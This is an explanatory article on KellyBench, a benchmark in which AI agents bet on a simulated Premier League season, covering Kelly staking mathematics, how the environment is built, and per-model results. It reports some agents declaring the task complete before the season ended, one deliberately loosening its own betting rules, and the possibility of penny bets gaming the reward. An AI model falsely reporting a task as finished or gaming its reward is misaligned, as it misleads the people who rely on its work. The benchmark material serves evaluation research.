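# KellyBench: frontier AI models betting on a simulated Premier League season

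## Betting odds, the bookmaker's margin and the Kelly rule

KellyBench tests AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task by themselves in many steps, using tools such as a command line. General Reasoning, a London start-up, released it in April 2026. Each agent receives a bankroll (the money it has to bet with), past football data and real bookmaker odds, and bets through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported that General Reasoning had tested eight systems and that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had lost money. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the developers' paper of 30 April, reports results for five models that each bet through the season five times. Each model lost money on average over its five runs.

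KellyBench is named after the Kelly rule, a formula for the share of a bankroll to stake on a favourable bet. To apply it, a bettor has to know the payout at the given odds, the bookmaker's margin and the probability that the bet will win.

### Odds, margin and edge

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back per pound staked, including the stake. A £10 bet at odds of 3.50 pays back £35 if it wins, a profit of £25, and nothing if it loses. The net odds are the decimal odds minus one, here 2.50, and give the profit per pound staked on a winning bet. The implied probability is one divided by the decimal odds, and is the chance of winning at which the bet would break even over many repetitions. Odds of 2.00 imply a probability of 50%.

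Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 3.75 on an away win. The implied probabilities are 50%, 28.57% and 26.67%, which add up to 105.2%. The true probabilities add up to 100%, since exactly one of the three results must happen. The surplus is the bookmaker's margin, also known as the overround or "vig". To collect £100 whatever the result, a bettor would have to stake £50 on the home win, £28.57 on the draw and £26.67 on the away win, a total of £105.24. That is a loss of about 5p per pound staked, which is also the expected loss of anyone who bets on this match without knowing more than the bookmaker.

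Dividing each implied probability by 1.052 removes the margin and gives a rough estimate of the bookmaker's own probability, which is 47.5% for the home win. This assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly over the three results, which may not be true. The margins in the data behind KellyBench ranged from 2% to 7%, depending on the bookmaker, and Grady and colleagues chose odds from the middle of that range, with a margin of about 5.3%.

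A loss of 5p per pound staked can add up to much more than 5% of a bankroll, because a bettor stakes the same money repeatedly. Someone who places 200 bets over a season, each worth 2% of the starting bankroll, stakes four times that bankroll in total and should expect to lose about a fifth of the starting bankroll.

To do better, a bettor needs an edge, which is the expected profit per pound staked, given the true probability of the outcome:

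edge = probability × odds − 1

The bet at 2.00 has an edge of −5% if the home team's true chance of winning is 47.5%, and an edge of 10% if it is 55%. The bet breaks even at 50%, so it is profitable only if the bookmaker's estimate of 47.5% is more than 2.5 percentage points too low. Because the teams play the match only once, nobody can observe the true probability, and the bettor has to rely on an estimate.

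### How much to stake

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956), who worked at Bell Labs, sought a practical meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy channel can carry. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over a private wire before anyone else, and can still bet at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake the whole bankroll each time, doubling it with every game.

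If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected bankroll, but it is a terrible plan. With a wire that is right 55% of the time, ten such bets in a row multiply the bankroll by 2.6 on average. However, the gambler has only about one chance in 395 of winning all ten and ending with 1,024 times the money, and otherwise ends with nothing.

Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction of the bankroll each time. Gains and losses then multiply, so a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the money. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so by the law of large numbers, the average growth in the logarithm of the bankroll approaches its expected value over a long series of bets. This is why Kelly maximised expected log wealth. The choice depends on the gambler reinvesting the winnings, not on how much they enjoy an extra pound. Kelly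 pointed out that a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and may not reinvest the winnings should maximise expected profit instead.

The rule follows in a few lines. Let f be the fraction of the bankroll staked, p the probability of winning and r the net odds. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + rf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The expected log growth per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

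and its slope is

g′(f) = rp/(1 + rf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f)

The slope falls steadily as f rises, so growth has a single peak, at the point where the slope is zero. There, rp(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + rf). Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f leaves

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

The numerator equals the edge, so the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the net odds. An edge of 10% at odds of 2.00 gives a stake of 10% of the bankroll. The same edge at odds of 11.00 gives a stake of 1%, because the bet loses nine times out of ten. If the edge is negative, the stake is zero.

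### Why overbetting destroys a bankroll

The table below applies the growth formula to a series of bets at odds of 2.00. In the middle columns, the bettor correctly believes that each bet has a 55% chance of winning. In the last two, the true chance is 47.5%, the bookmaker's estimate in the invented match. Growth is in natural logarithms, which are nearly the same as percentages for small changes.

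| Stake (share of bankroll) | Growth per bet, true chance 55% | £100 after 100 bets, typically | Growth per bet, true chance 47.5% | £100 after 100 bets, typically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +0.22% | £124 | −0.16% | £86 |
| 5% | +0.38% | £146 | −0.38% | £69 |
| 10% (the Kelly stake at 55%) | +0.50% | £165 | −1.00% | £37 |
| 20% | −0.01% | £99 | −3.05% | £5 |
| 30% | −1.62% | £20 | −6.26% | £0.19 |

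At the Kelly stake, the bankroll grows by about 0.5% per bet. Doubling the stake to 20% of the bankroll eliminates that growth, and 55 wins and 45 losses leave the bettor slightly poorer than at the start. At a 30% stake, a bettor with a real edge of 10%, which is very large for football, typically loses four-fifths of the bankroll in a hundred bets.

The last two columns show the effect of misjudging the probability. A bettor who estimates a 55% chance of winning when the true chance is 47.5% stakes 10% of the bankroll and loses about 1% of the bankroll per bet. Roughly half of that loss comes from the bookmaker's margin. The other half comes from the size of the swings in the bankroll, and a smaller stake would have avoided most of that half.

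Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting for blackjack, learned of Kelly's paper from Shannon in 1960 and used the rule at the casino tables. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, shows that growth falls to zero at about twice the Kelly stake. Above that point, the bankroll almost surely falls below any positive sum eventually, however good the bets are. A bettor who always stakes only a fraction of the bankroll never reaches zero. Ruin, the loss of the entire bankroll, happens only if the bettor stakes everything or can no longer afford the minimum stake.

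Betting too much does more harm than betting too little, which is the argument for fractional Kelly, or staking a fixed part, such as a half or a quarter, of what the rule prescribes. Thorp calculated that half Kelly keeps three-quarters of the growth when the bettor's probabilities are right, and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll from one in two to one in eight. If the true edge is half what the bettor thinks, full Kelly produces no growth, and half Kelly is the right stake. Thorp thought estimates of an edge were more likely to be too high than too low, partly because a system found by searching through past data may owe some of its apparent success to the search.

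Thorp also tested the rule on sports betting. Over 101 days in early 1994, betting with a computer scientist's system and a $50,000 bankroll made a profit of $123,000 on total stakes of about $2 million. The typical edge was about 6%. Thorp deliberately kept the estimates of the edge low because staking too much does more harm than staking too little. He and the computer scientist stopped after the test, mostly because the system needed someone in Nevada to carry large amounts of cash between casinos.

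Two things complicate using the Kelly rule over a football season. First, several matches often take place on the same day, so a bettor has to choose several stakes before knowing any of the results. For two independent even-money bets with an edge of 10% each, Thorp's formula barely lowers the stakes, from 10% to 9.9% apiece. But if the two bets always win or lose together, each stake should be only half that of a single bet. Different bets on one match can be almost this closely linked. Second, the rule's advantages appear in the long run, which can be very long. With a coin that lands the right way 51% of the time, the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, compared with the 380 matches in a Premier League season, it is ahead of a stake of 1% or 3% by only half a standard deviation.

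### Being nearer the truth than the bookmaker

The Kelly rule takes the probabilities as given, but in practice estimating them is the hard part. At odds without a margin, a bettor who follows the rule gains in the long run only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's.

Grady and colleagues write this as an equation. Let p* be the true probabilities of the possible results, q those implied by the odds and p the bettor's own. The expected log growth is then

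g = D(p*||q) − D(p*||p)

where D(a||b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities b lie from the probabilities a. It is the sum over all results of a × ln(a/b), and it is zero only when the two sets agree. The first term is the bookmaker's error and the second the bettor's.

The equation assumes that the bettor divides the whole bankroll among the results in proportion to p. In a contest with two outcomes at odds of 2.00, putting 55% on one side and 45% on the other has the same effect as staking 10% on the first and keeping the rest. If the true chance of the first outcome is 55% and the bookmaker's odds imply 50%, a bettor who correctly estimates 55% gets the 0.5% growth per bet found above. If the bettor estimates 60% instead, the Kelly stake rises to 20% and the growth disappears, because the estimate is now about as far above the true chance as the bookmaker's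 is below it. Overconfidence in the forecast therefore has the same effect as overbetting.

A margin makes it harder to bet profitably, because holding back money by betting on every side now costs money. In the invented match, a bettor who knew the home team's true chance was 49% would have a better estimate than the bookmaker's 47.5% but still no reason to back the home team, because the bet at 2.00 has an edge of −2%. When every available bet has a negative edge, Kelly's solution is to place none.

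Nobody can observe p*, so the two errors in the equation cannot be measured directly, but the difference between them can be, using a score called log loss. For a single match, log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. A probability of 50% scores 0.69, 25% scores 1.39 and 5% scores 3.00, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The score for a season is the average over its matches, and lower is better. Over many matches, the bookmaker's log loss minus the bettor's approaches the growth rate in the equation. Grady and colleagues report the reverse, the model's log loss minus the market's on the bets placed, so a positive number means the model's forecasts were worse than the market's.

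Differences of a few hundredths deserve attention, though they look tiny. Someone who knows nothing about the invented match and gives each of the three results a probability of one third scores 1.10 whatever happens. The bookmaker's probabilities, if they are correct, score about 1.06 on average. In an even match like this one, the gap between complete ignorance and perfect knowledge of the probabilities is therefore only about 0.04.

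Even a better average score does not guarantee a profit. Bettors place money where their own probability most exceeds the one implied by the odds, and those are the matches where their model is most likely to be wrong. Bill Benter built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong that corrected for this. According to Grady and colleagues, it first estimated each horse's chance from data about the horse and the race, then combined that estimate with the probability implied by the public's betting, which contains information that the model lacks.

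A plain average illustrates the effect, though Benter's statistical method was more complex. If the model gives the home team a 55% chance of winning and the bookmaker gives it 47.5%, the average is 51.25%. At odds of 2.00, this reduces the edge from 10% to 2.5% and the Kelly stake to a quarter of its former size. Even after blending, Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount, and he also limited his stakes because large bets moved the odds against him. He reported significant profits over five years of betting with the system.

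## How KellyBench simulates a Premier League season

KellyBench gives an AI agent much the same job that Benter did in Hong Kong, but with football instead of horse racing. The agent builds a forecasting model from past data, compares the model's probabilities with the odds and decides how much to stake. Because the season is already over, the software can replay it one day at a time and settle every bet against the real result.

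### The company behind the test

Six people at General Reasoning wrote the KellyBench paper, including co-founders Ross Taylor, Chengxi Taylor and Kip Parker. According to *General Reasoning*, a profile on the AI Engineer conference website, Ross Taylor is the chief executive and previously led the reasoning team at Meta AI, where he worked on the language models Llama 2 and Llama 3.

General Reasoning builds infrastructure for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more. This requires an environment, software that sets the task, carries out the model's actions and calculates the reward. The company's platform, OpenReward, had more than 330 environments when its public beta opened in 2026, and KellyBench is available there to anyone. According to OpenReward, each action in an environment returns some text and, optionally,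 a reward and a signal that the task is over. An environment built this way can therefore be used to train models as well as test them.

General Reasoning benefits if AI developers conclude that their models need practice in environments like this one. Grady and colleagues argue for a cultural shift in testing, from fixed sets of tasks to complex worlds in which agents learn from experience, and the company hosts such worlds. It also charges for BackSearch, which lets agents search old news and company filings as they stood on a chosen date. This is useful for backtests (trials of a strategy on past data). Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), a newsletter that discussed KellyBench in May, is also an interested party, as it describes General Reasoning as a portfolio company of the investor Air Street.

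The company cannot influence the match results, and other researchers can repeat the test if they can afford it. The company's commercial interest matters more for choices that determine how hard the test is, such as which odds and data the agents receive.

### One matchday

A matchday in KellyBench is a date on which at least one Premier League match took place. The test season has 380 matches over 120 matchdays, or about three per matchday. The agent has four tools, which show the day's matches and odds, place a bet, report the bankroll and advance to the next matchday.

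The season opened on 11 August 2023 with a single match between newly promoted Burnley, the home side, and Manchester City, the reigning champions. Grady and colleagues reproduce what happened that day in one run by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. The agent had already trained a forecasting model on ten seasons of data and written a short program to apply it to each day's matches. It looked up the odds, then ran the program.

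The table shows the five bets on offer. "Over 2.5 goals" wins if the teams score three or more goals in total, and "under 2.5" wins if they score two or fewer. The program used quarter Kelly with a bankroll of £220. The edges and quarter-Kelly amounts follow from the formulas given earlier.

| Bet | Odds | Agent's probability | Edge | Quarter Kelly | Actual stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.00 | 40.1% | +221% | £17.35 | £17 |
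| Draw | 5.50 | 26.9% | +48% | £5.86 | £6 |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 33.0% | −56% | none | none |
| Over 2.5 goals | 1.67 | 50.5% | −16% | none | none |
| Under 2.5 goals | 2.20 | 49.5% | +9% | £4.08 | £5 |

The odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, before removing the margin, and the agent's model estimated 40.1%. That edge of 221% is far larger than a professional bettor would expect to find, but the program handled it like any other edge. The last stake is higher than the formula gives, probably because the program sets a minimum stake. Grady and colleagues report minimums of £2 to £5 in this AI model's runs.

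The agent placed the three bets one at a time, and the software deducted each stake from the bankroll immediately. The software settled the bets when the agent moved on to the next matchday. Manchester City had won 3–0, so all three bets lost, leaving the bankroll at £192, down from £220. In the published results, which rescale the starting bankroll to £100,000, this is about £87,300.

The agent then received the result and the players' statistics, and the date changed to 12 August. The agent could now retrain its model on the new data, change its staking rule or run the same program again.

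KellyBench takes its odds from the historical record, and they stay the same however much the agent stakes. This makes betting easier in one respect than it was for Benter, whose large bets moved the odds. The only upper limit on a bet is the agent's bankroll. This simplification is reasonable for a bankroll of £220, but less so for the £100,000 shown in the published charts.

### Data

Agents receive two sets of historical data. The first covers Premier League matches from the 1993–94 season onwards. The earliest records contain only the date, the teams and the score. Half-time scores start in 1995–96, and shots, fouls, corners, cards and the referee's name start in 2000–01. Odds from several bookmakers start in 2002–03, so an agent preparing for the 2023–24 season can test a betting strategy against 21 seasons of odds.

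The second set covers individual players from 2008 onwards. It includes the top divisions of England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France, England's second division (the Championship), domestic cups and European club competitions. For each match, it lists the line-ups and each player's minutes, goals, assists, shots, tackles, interceptions and cards, along with their age, height and position. Some records also include expected goals, an estimate of how many goals a player's shots would usually produce given the difficulty of each shot. An agent could use these data to estimate the effect of a transfer or judge a promoted club from its players' records in other competitions.

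At the start of the season, the agent has only the data from earlier seasons. It receives the new season's results, player statistics and line-ups only after each matchday, so it has to bet without knowing who will play. It bets at closing odds, the last ones before kick-off, and by then the bookmaker may know the line-ups.

KellyBench does not include a news archive. Grady and colleagues explain that it is hard to reconstruct what a bettor could have read on a given day without either letting in later information or narrowing the task too much. They regard football as a good compromise because line-ups and statistics are detailed and easy to date.

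The odds come from Bet365 or, when Bet365's are missing, from Gamebookers or Interwetten. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that Asian handicaps, bets in which one team starts with an imaginary lead, would be more realistic for a professional betting fund. They chose the five simpler bets because the data are public and the results are easier to interpret. They intend to use odds from a betting exchange, where customers bet against one another, in a future version.

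### Tools and memory

The agent does its modelling in a sandbox, an isolated computer with four processors, 16 GB of memory and the usual Python libraries for data analysis. This is about as powerful as an ordinary laptop, which is enough for the statistical models common in football forecasting but not for training large neural networks. Seven general-purpose tools let the agent run commands, search, read, write and edit files, and keep a to-do list. They match the tools in Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which also developed at least one of the tested models.

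The sandbox has no internet access, so that agents can't look up the scores. The software rejects commands that resemble attempts to go online, and an agent that makes a third attempt is disqualified and loses its bankroll. The instructions also require agents to follow a rules-based strategy instead of betting on intuition.

A whole season produces more text than many models can process at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. KellyBench runs used between about 100,000 and 1.7 million distinct tokens. General Reasoning therefore ran the models in a harness (software that gives a model tools and manages its memory) that uses a method from *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). When the agent's history approaches the limit, a separate tool summarizes it. The agent then continues with only the original task and the summary in its context.

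Wu and colleagues developed this method for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. It improved results by an average of 4.5% over keeping the full history, without extra training. However, those agents could make at most 60 tool calls per question, while agents in KellyBench make 500 to 1,000 in a run. A summary that leaves out the staking rule or a known bug could affect months of bets. Agents can guard against this by saving their programs and notes as files, which remain in the sandbox after the context is condensed. Grady and colleagues also tried one model in the Claude Code harness, where it did no better.

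### The reward

After each matchday, the software calculates a reward equal to the change in the natural logarithm of the bankroll. If W₁ is the starting bankroll and Wₜ the bankroll at the start of matchday t, before any bets, the reward for that day is

rₜ = ln Wₜ₊₁ − ln Wₜ

On the opening day described above, the reward was ln 192 − ln 220, or about −0.136. Over a season of T matchdays, the rewards add up to

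R = (ln W₂ − ln W₁) + (ln W₃ − ln W₂) + … + (ln Wₜ₊₁ − ln Wₜ), with t = T in the last bracket

Every term except the first and last bankroll appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel out. What remains is the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the starting one:

R = ln(final bankroll / starting bankroll)

How the bankroll changes along the way therefore doesn't affect the total reward. If two agents start with £220 and end with £180, both score −0.20, even if one loses money steadily and the other reaches £400 first. Since the Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll, an agent that follows it with accurate probabilities also maximises its expected reward.

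Splitting the total into daily amounts mainly helps with training, because a model receives 120 pieces of feedback in a season instead of one. Each piece is very noisy, since even a good bet at odds of 2.00 with a 55% chance of winning produces a negative reward 45% of the time. The calculation needs only the scores and the odds, so no person or AI model has to judge the agent's work.

The published rankings use the average return, which penalizes reckless betting less than the reward does. If one run doubles the bankroll and another loses all of it, the average return is 0%, the same as for two runs that break even. The logarithmic reward is 0.69 for doubling the bankroll and negative infinity for losing all of it, so no gain in another run could make up for the loss.

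### At least one bet per matchday

The software does not advance to the next matchday until the agent has placed at least one bet. Grady and colleagues added this rule so that agents would put effort into building models instead of sitting out the season. Without it, an agent could get a 0% return by doing nothing, which would beat the average return of every AI model in the paper.

The rule departs from Kelly's advice to stake nothing when no bet has a positive edge, but complying costs very little. A one-penny bet is enough, and Grady and colleagues explicitly allow such bets as a way to preserve capital. An agent that bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would stake £1.20 in total, so it could lose at most about 0.5% of its bankroll. With a margin of around 5%, its expected loss would be about 6p.

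So the rule does not force significant losses. An agent that concludes it cannot beat the bookmaker can place penny bets and finish the season with almost exactly the money it started with. Larger losses come from staking more than the rule requires, whether on purpose or by mistake. Penny bets could also weaken KellyBench as a training environment, since a model might learn to avoid negative rewards by placing them and never learn to forecast football.

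### Seasons, length and cost

KellyBench has five scenarios. Three are for training models and two, both set in the 2023–24 season, are for testing them.

| Scenario | Season | Purpose | Starting bankroll | Matchdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Millennium | 2000–01 | Training | £100 | 97 |
| Post-Crash | 2010–11 | Training | £150 | 105 |
| Covid Season | 2020–21 | Training | £200 | 148 |
| Recent Season | 2023–24 | Test | £220 | 120 |
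| Recent Season with literature | 2023–24 | Test | £220 | 120 |

The training seasons come from different periods so that team strengths, odds and playing conditions vary. In 2020–21, for example, pandemic restrictions still limited crowds, and home advantage had already declined at the end of the previous season. A model that assumed the old home advantage would have overrated home teams.

Grady and colleagues date the historical odds from 2002–03, two years after the season in the earliest scenario began, and do not explain which odds an agent would bet at in that scenario. The agent would also have no player statistics, which start in 2008. Neither gap affects the published results, which all come from the 2023–24 season.

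The second test scenario adds a research library to the sandbox, with a long research report and more than 30 academic papers on football forecasting, expected goals, forecast scoring and Kelly betting. The library partly makes up for the lack of internet access, since a person new to the subject would probably start by reading about it.

Routine steps use up many of the 500 to 1,000 tool calls in a run. Viewing the odds, placing one bet and advancing takes three calls per matchday, or 360 over the season. That leaves 140 to 640 for additional bets, exploring the data, building a model, running it each day and fixing it when something goes wrong.

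One run with a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, so five runs cost about $10,000. Grady and colleagues cite this cost as one reason they tested on a single season. They also expect that most academic researchers could not afford to test systems in which several agents work together or one agent improves its strategy over many attempts.

### Other ways to test forecasting and trading

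Machine learning competitions test some of the same skills. OpenAI's MLE-Bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The data are fixed and the agent has a clear target. Agents have become good at these competitions. Air Street Press reported that one system, ML-Master 2.0, won medals in 56% of them with a 24-hour time limit. But in KellyBench, the teams change during the season, and a forecast that would do well in a competition still loses money if the bookmaker's is better.

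Forecasting tests ask about events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have memorised the answers. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. They declined to bet on 81 of 416 occasions.

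The World Cup test differs from KellyBench mainly in that each bet stood alone. A model that lost $100 on one match could still bet $100 on the next, so it could not go bankrupt and had no reason to protect a bankroll. Its maximum stake also did not grow with its winnings. The best policy in that situation is to maximise expected profit, as Kelly pointed out about a gambler with a fixed weekly allowance. The World Cup test measures how well models forecast and choose bets, but not how well they manage money over a season.

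Live trading tests do have a running balance. *AI-Trader* (2025) covers American and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and its agents make decisions every hour or every day. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives agents live prices, news and social media signals, so future information can't leak into the test. But live tests can only run in real time. In *LiveMACE* (2026), five models traded six cryptocurrencies and seventeen American shares with virtual money for about 30 days. Over such a short period, a rise or fall in the whole market can affect results more than the quality of the trading does, and *AI-Trader* found that results depended heavily on market conditions.

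KellyBench can replay a nine-month season at any time, as often as the budget allows, and every model faces the same matches at the same odds. The drawback is that the results were public before developers trained the models. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. It includes fees and replays the historical record of offers and trades, so an agent must also decide whether to accept an existing price or offer its own and wait. In KellyBench, each bet has a single price, which the agent can only accept or decline.

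## What each model did and how much it lost

General Reasoning published KellyBench results twice in April 2026. The first version, from early April, covers eight models that each attempted the season three times. The 30 April paper covers five models that each attempted it five times. Every model lost money on average in both versions, but the averages differ and the two best models swap places, so news reports from early April do not match the paper.

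### The early April results

AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, summarized the first version based on a Financial Times report. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average loss. The table gives the results that General Reasoning or the press reported for five of the eight models.

| Model | Developer | Result over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Average return of −11% |
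| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Average return of −13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | One run at +33.7%, another at −100% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Average return of nearly −90%, or a total loss, depending on the report |
| Trinity | Arcee | Two runs without a single bet |

The other three were GLM-5 from the Beijing company Z.ai, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also from Google.

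Reports disagree on how much Grok lost. AI Directory wrote that it lost everything, while *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet* (2026), an article on the website of the online broker Webull, put the loss at nearly 90%. In two of its three runs, Grok got stuck in a loop and declared the task complete before the season ended. In the third, it went bankrupt.

The average depends on how one counts the two unfinished runs. If each counts as a total loss, the average return is −100%. If each counts at the money left when the agent stopped, an average of −90% means those two runs had lost about 85% each. Grady and colleagues do not say which method they used. Either way, the average is weak evidence of how well Grok would have bet over a full season.

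Trinity's results are even harder to interpret. In two of its three runs, the agent either did not find the betting tools or did not call them correctly. Because it placed no bets, it could not get past the opening match and kept all its money. The 0% returns from these runs therefore don't measure how well it bets.

Grady and colleagues left Grok 4.20, Trinity and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite out of the second version because these models could not reliably complete the season. They describe what went wrong for Grok and Trinity but give only this general reason for Flash Lite.

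### The results of 30 April

General Reasoning ran the five remaining models at maximum reasoning effort. It also lengthened its checklist for judging the agents' strategies from 44 points in early April, according to Webull, to 52 in the paper.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 |
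| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, one each by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six ended in ruin. The average return over all 25 was about −45%.

GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets without ever going bankrupt, which is puzzling because an agent has to place at least 120, one per matchday, to complete the season. Either the count leaves out some token bets or some runs stopped early, but Grady and colleagues do not say which.

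KellyBench increased the number of runs from three to five to compare the models more reliably. The published figures suggest that it kept the first three runs and added two. Without its best and worst runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averages −11%, the same as its result from early April. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives −13.6%, which also matches its early April result.

If so, each model's two new runs were its best and its worst. Claude's first three returns were between about −19% and 0%, and the next two were +21.5% and −44.7%, which barely changed its average. GPT-5.4's new runs returned +34.1% and −32.9%. They averaged slightly above zero, which raised the model's average by almost six percentage points and put it ahead of Claude, although the difference between the two models is not statistically significant.

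### How the five models bet

Most agents built standard statistical models. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, such as a team's recent results, and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree sorts matches through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages many such trees, and gradient boosting builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

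Some agents used methods designed for sport. A team's Elo rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and changes more after a surprising result. A Poisson model uses the average number of goals each team is expected to score to calculate the probability of every possible score. If the home team averages 1.5 goals and the away team 1.0, the simplest version puts the chance of a 0–0 draw at e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

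GPT-5.4 put the most work into building its models, averaging 848 tool calls per run. It used logistic regression, sometimes combined with random forests, with Elo ratings and recent form as inputs. It checked the models with walk-forward tests, which repeatedly train a model on earlier matches and test it on the next ones, because a real bettor has only past results to work from. GPT-5.4 changed its strategy during the season in all five runs and retrained its models on new results in three of them. It usually staked a fixed share of its bankroll, between 4% and 8%, instead of applying the Kelly rule. In one run, it spent about 160 tool calls on modelling before placing its first bet, and later switched to penny bets.

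GPT-5.4's most elaborate strategy produced its worst return, −32.9%. The agent tracked the profits of four betting rules and switched to whichever had done best so far. GPT-5.4's best run used a random forest and a logistic regression, and staked 8% of the bankroll at a time. The bankroll rose from £220 to a peak of £496, and the agent then lost ten bets in a row in March and April. The run recovered when an £8.64 bet at odds of 10.00 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa paid back £86.40. If that stake was the usual 8%, the bankroll was £108 before the bet and about £186 after it. The agent finished the season with £295.

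Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest tool calls, averaging 564 per run. It usually combined several models based on decision trees, with 41 to 63 inputs, and staked 15% to 25% of the Kelly amount. In three runs, it used the same programs all season. One of these was its most profitable run, at +21.5%. A backtest of that strategy before the season had shown a return of 9,858%, because the agent had tested the model on matches used to train it. Grady and colleagues attribute the real profit to cautious staking, including a limit of 8% of the bankroll per bet.

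Another of Claude's runs began with the £28 loss on Burnley against Manchester City described earlier. The agent concluded that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win in general. It switched to a Poisson model and moved the probabilities towards those implied by the odds, much as Benter had done. The bankroll fell to £135 before recovering to £219, a return of −0.3%. In a third run, the agent found in a backtest that draws with an estimated edge above 20% had returned 15.4%, but it bet on only ten draws all season and lost 13.8%. A fourth run lost about 19%, judging by the average, and the worst run lost 44.7%.

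GLM-5 tried a different method in almost every run. It was unusually good at describing what was wrong with its models but rarely fixed them. In its best run, which lost 14.3%, it estimated each team's strength from past results and predicted goals with a Poisson model. It wrote three reports on its own mistakes, in which it correctly identified two errors, a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage. It noted in one report that home teams given a 40% chance of winning had won only about 30% of the time. It left both errors in the model, but became stricter about which bets to accept, and the bankroll recovered somewhat from a low of £93.

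In GLM-5's second-best run, the agent retrained a random forest after every matchday, and wins on outsiders took the bankroll to £464. The agent kept backing outsiders over the last fifteen matchdays and finished with £155, a loss of 29.7%. Another run lost 62.1% using a logistic regression that predicted the right result 50.5% of the time. The agent had recognized on the first day that this was barely better than a simple guess. One run staked only a quarter of the Kelly amount but still went bankrupt after reaching matchday 76. The remaining run lost about 52%, judging by the average.

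Gemini 3.1 Pro placed the most bets and had the widest range of returns. Three of its five runs ended in ruin, one lost 63.6% and one gained 33.7%. In the profitable run, the agent used gradient boosting, retrained its models every day and placed small fractional Kelly bets. A bug in its code calculated stakes from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll, so they did not grow with its winnings.

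The run that lost 63.6% used a random forest whose only inputs were five columns of bookmaker odds. Such a model has no information that the bookmaker lacks, so most of its disagreements with the odds are noise. After a lucky £100 bet, the agent settled on this strategy on the second matchday and left it running for the rest of the season.

Gemini's three ruined runs failed in different ways. In one, the agent staked 38% of its bankroll across thirteen bets on the second matchday and never recovered. In another, it deliberately loosened its rules to accept bets with an estimated edge as low as −10%. In the third, it staked £10 at a time using a model it never updated.

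Grady and colleagues argue that Gemini's results show the importance of retraining, since the one run that used new data made a profit and the other four lost 91% on average. This is weak evidence, because Gemini also staked more carefully in the profitable run than in the ruined ones, and one such run is too few to separate the effects of retraining and staking from luck.

Kimi K2.5 lost 77.7%, about 82% and about 89% of its bankroll in three runs, and all of it in the other two. Its agents wrote reasonable programs but often failed to run them. In one of the runs that lost everything, the agent built a gradient-boosting model with eighteen inputs but never ran the script that would have produced its predictions. It also sent about fifty meaningless commands in a row and accidentally staked 98% of the bankroll through a malformed call. In the other, the agent dropped its rule against betting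 on unlikely results and eventually bet everything it had left.

The run that lost about 89% had the highest share of winning bets of the 25 runs, at 62.3%. If every bet had the same stake and odds, that share would be profitable only at odds above 1.61. The run did well at first with a Poisson model, and its bankroll peaked at £374. But it stopped using the model in mid-December, its tool calls became garbled, and it ended the season with £25. The run that lost about 82% relied on each club's totals since 1993, and estimated an edge of 233% on a bet on Sheffield United, who were at the bottom of the league.

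### Declaring the season over too early

In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the season over before it had ended. This was avoidable, because the software closes the simulation after settling the last matchday's bets and reports the final bankroll and total profit or loss. An agent that has not received this report still has matches to bet on, unless it has run out of money.

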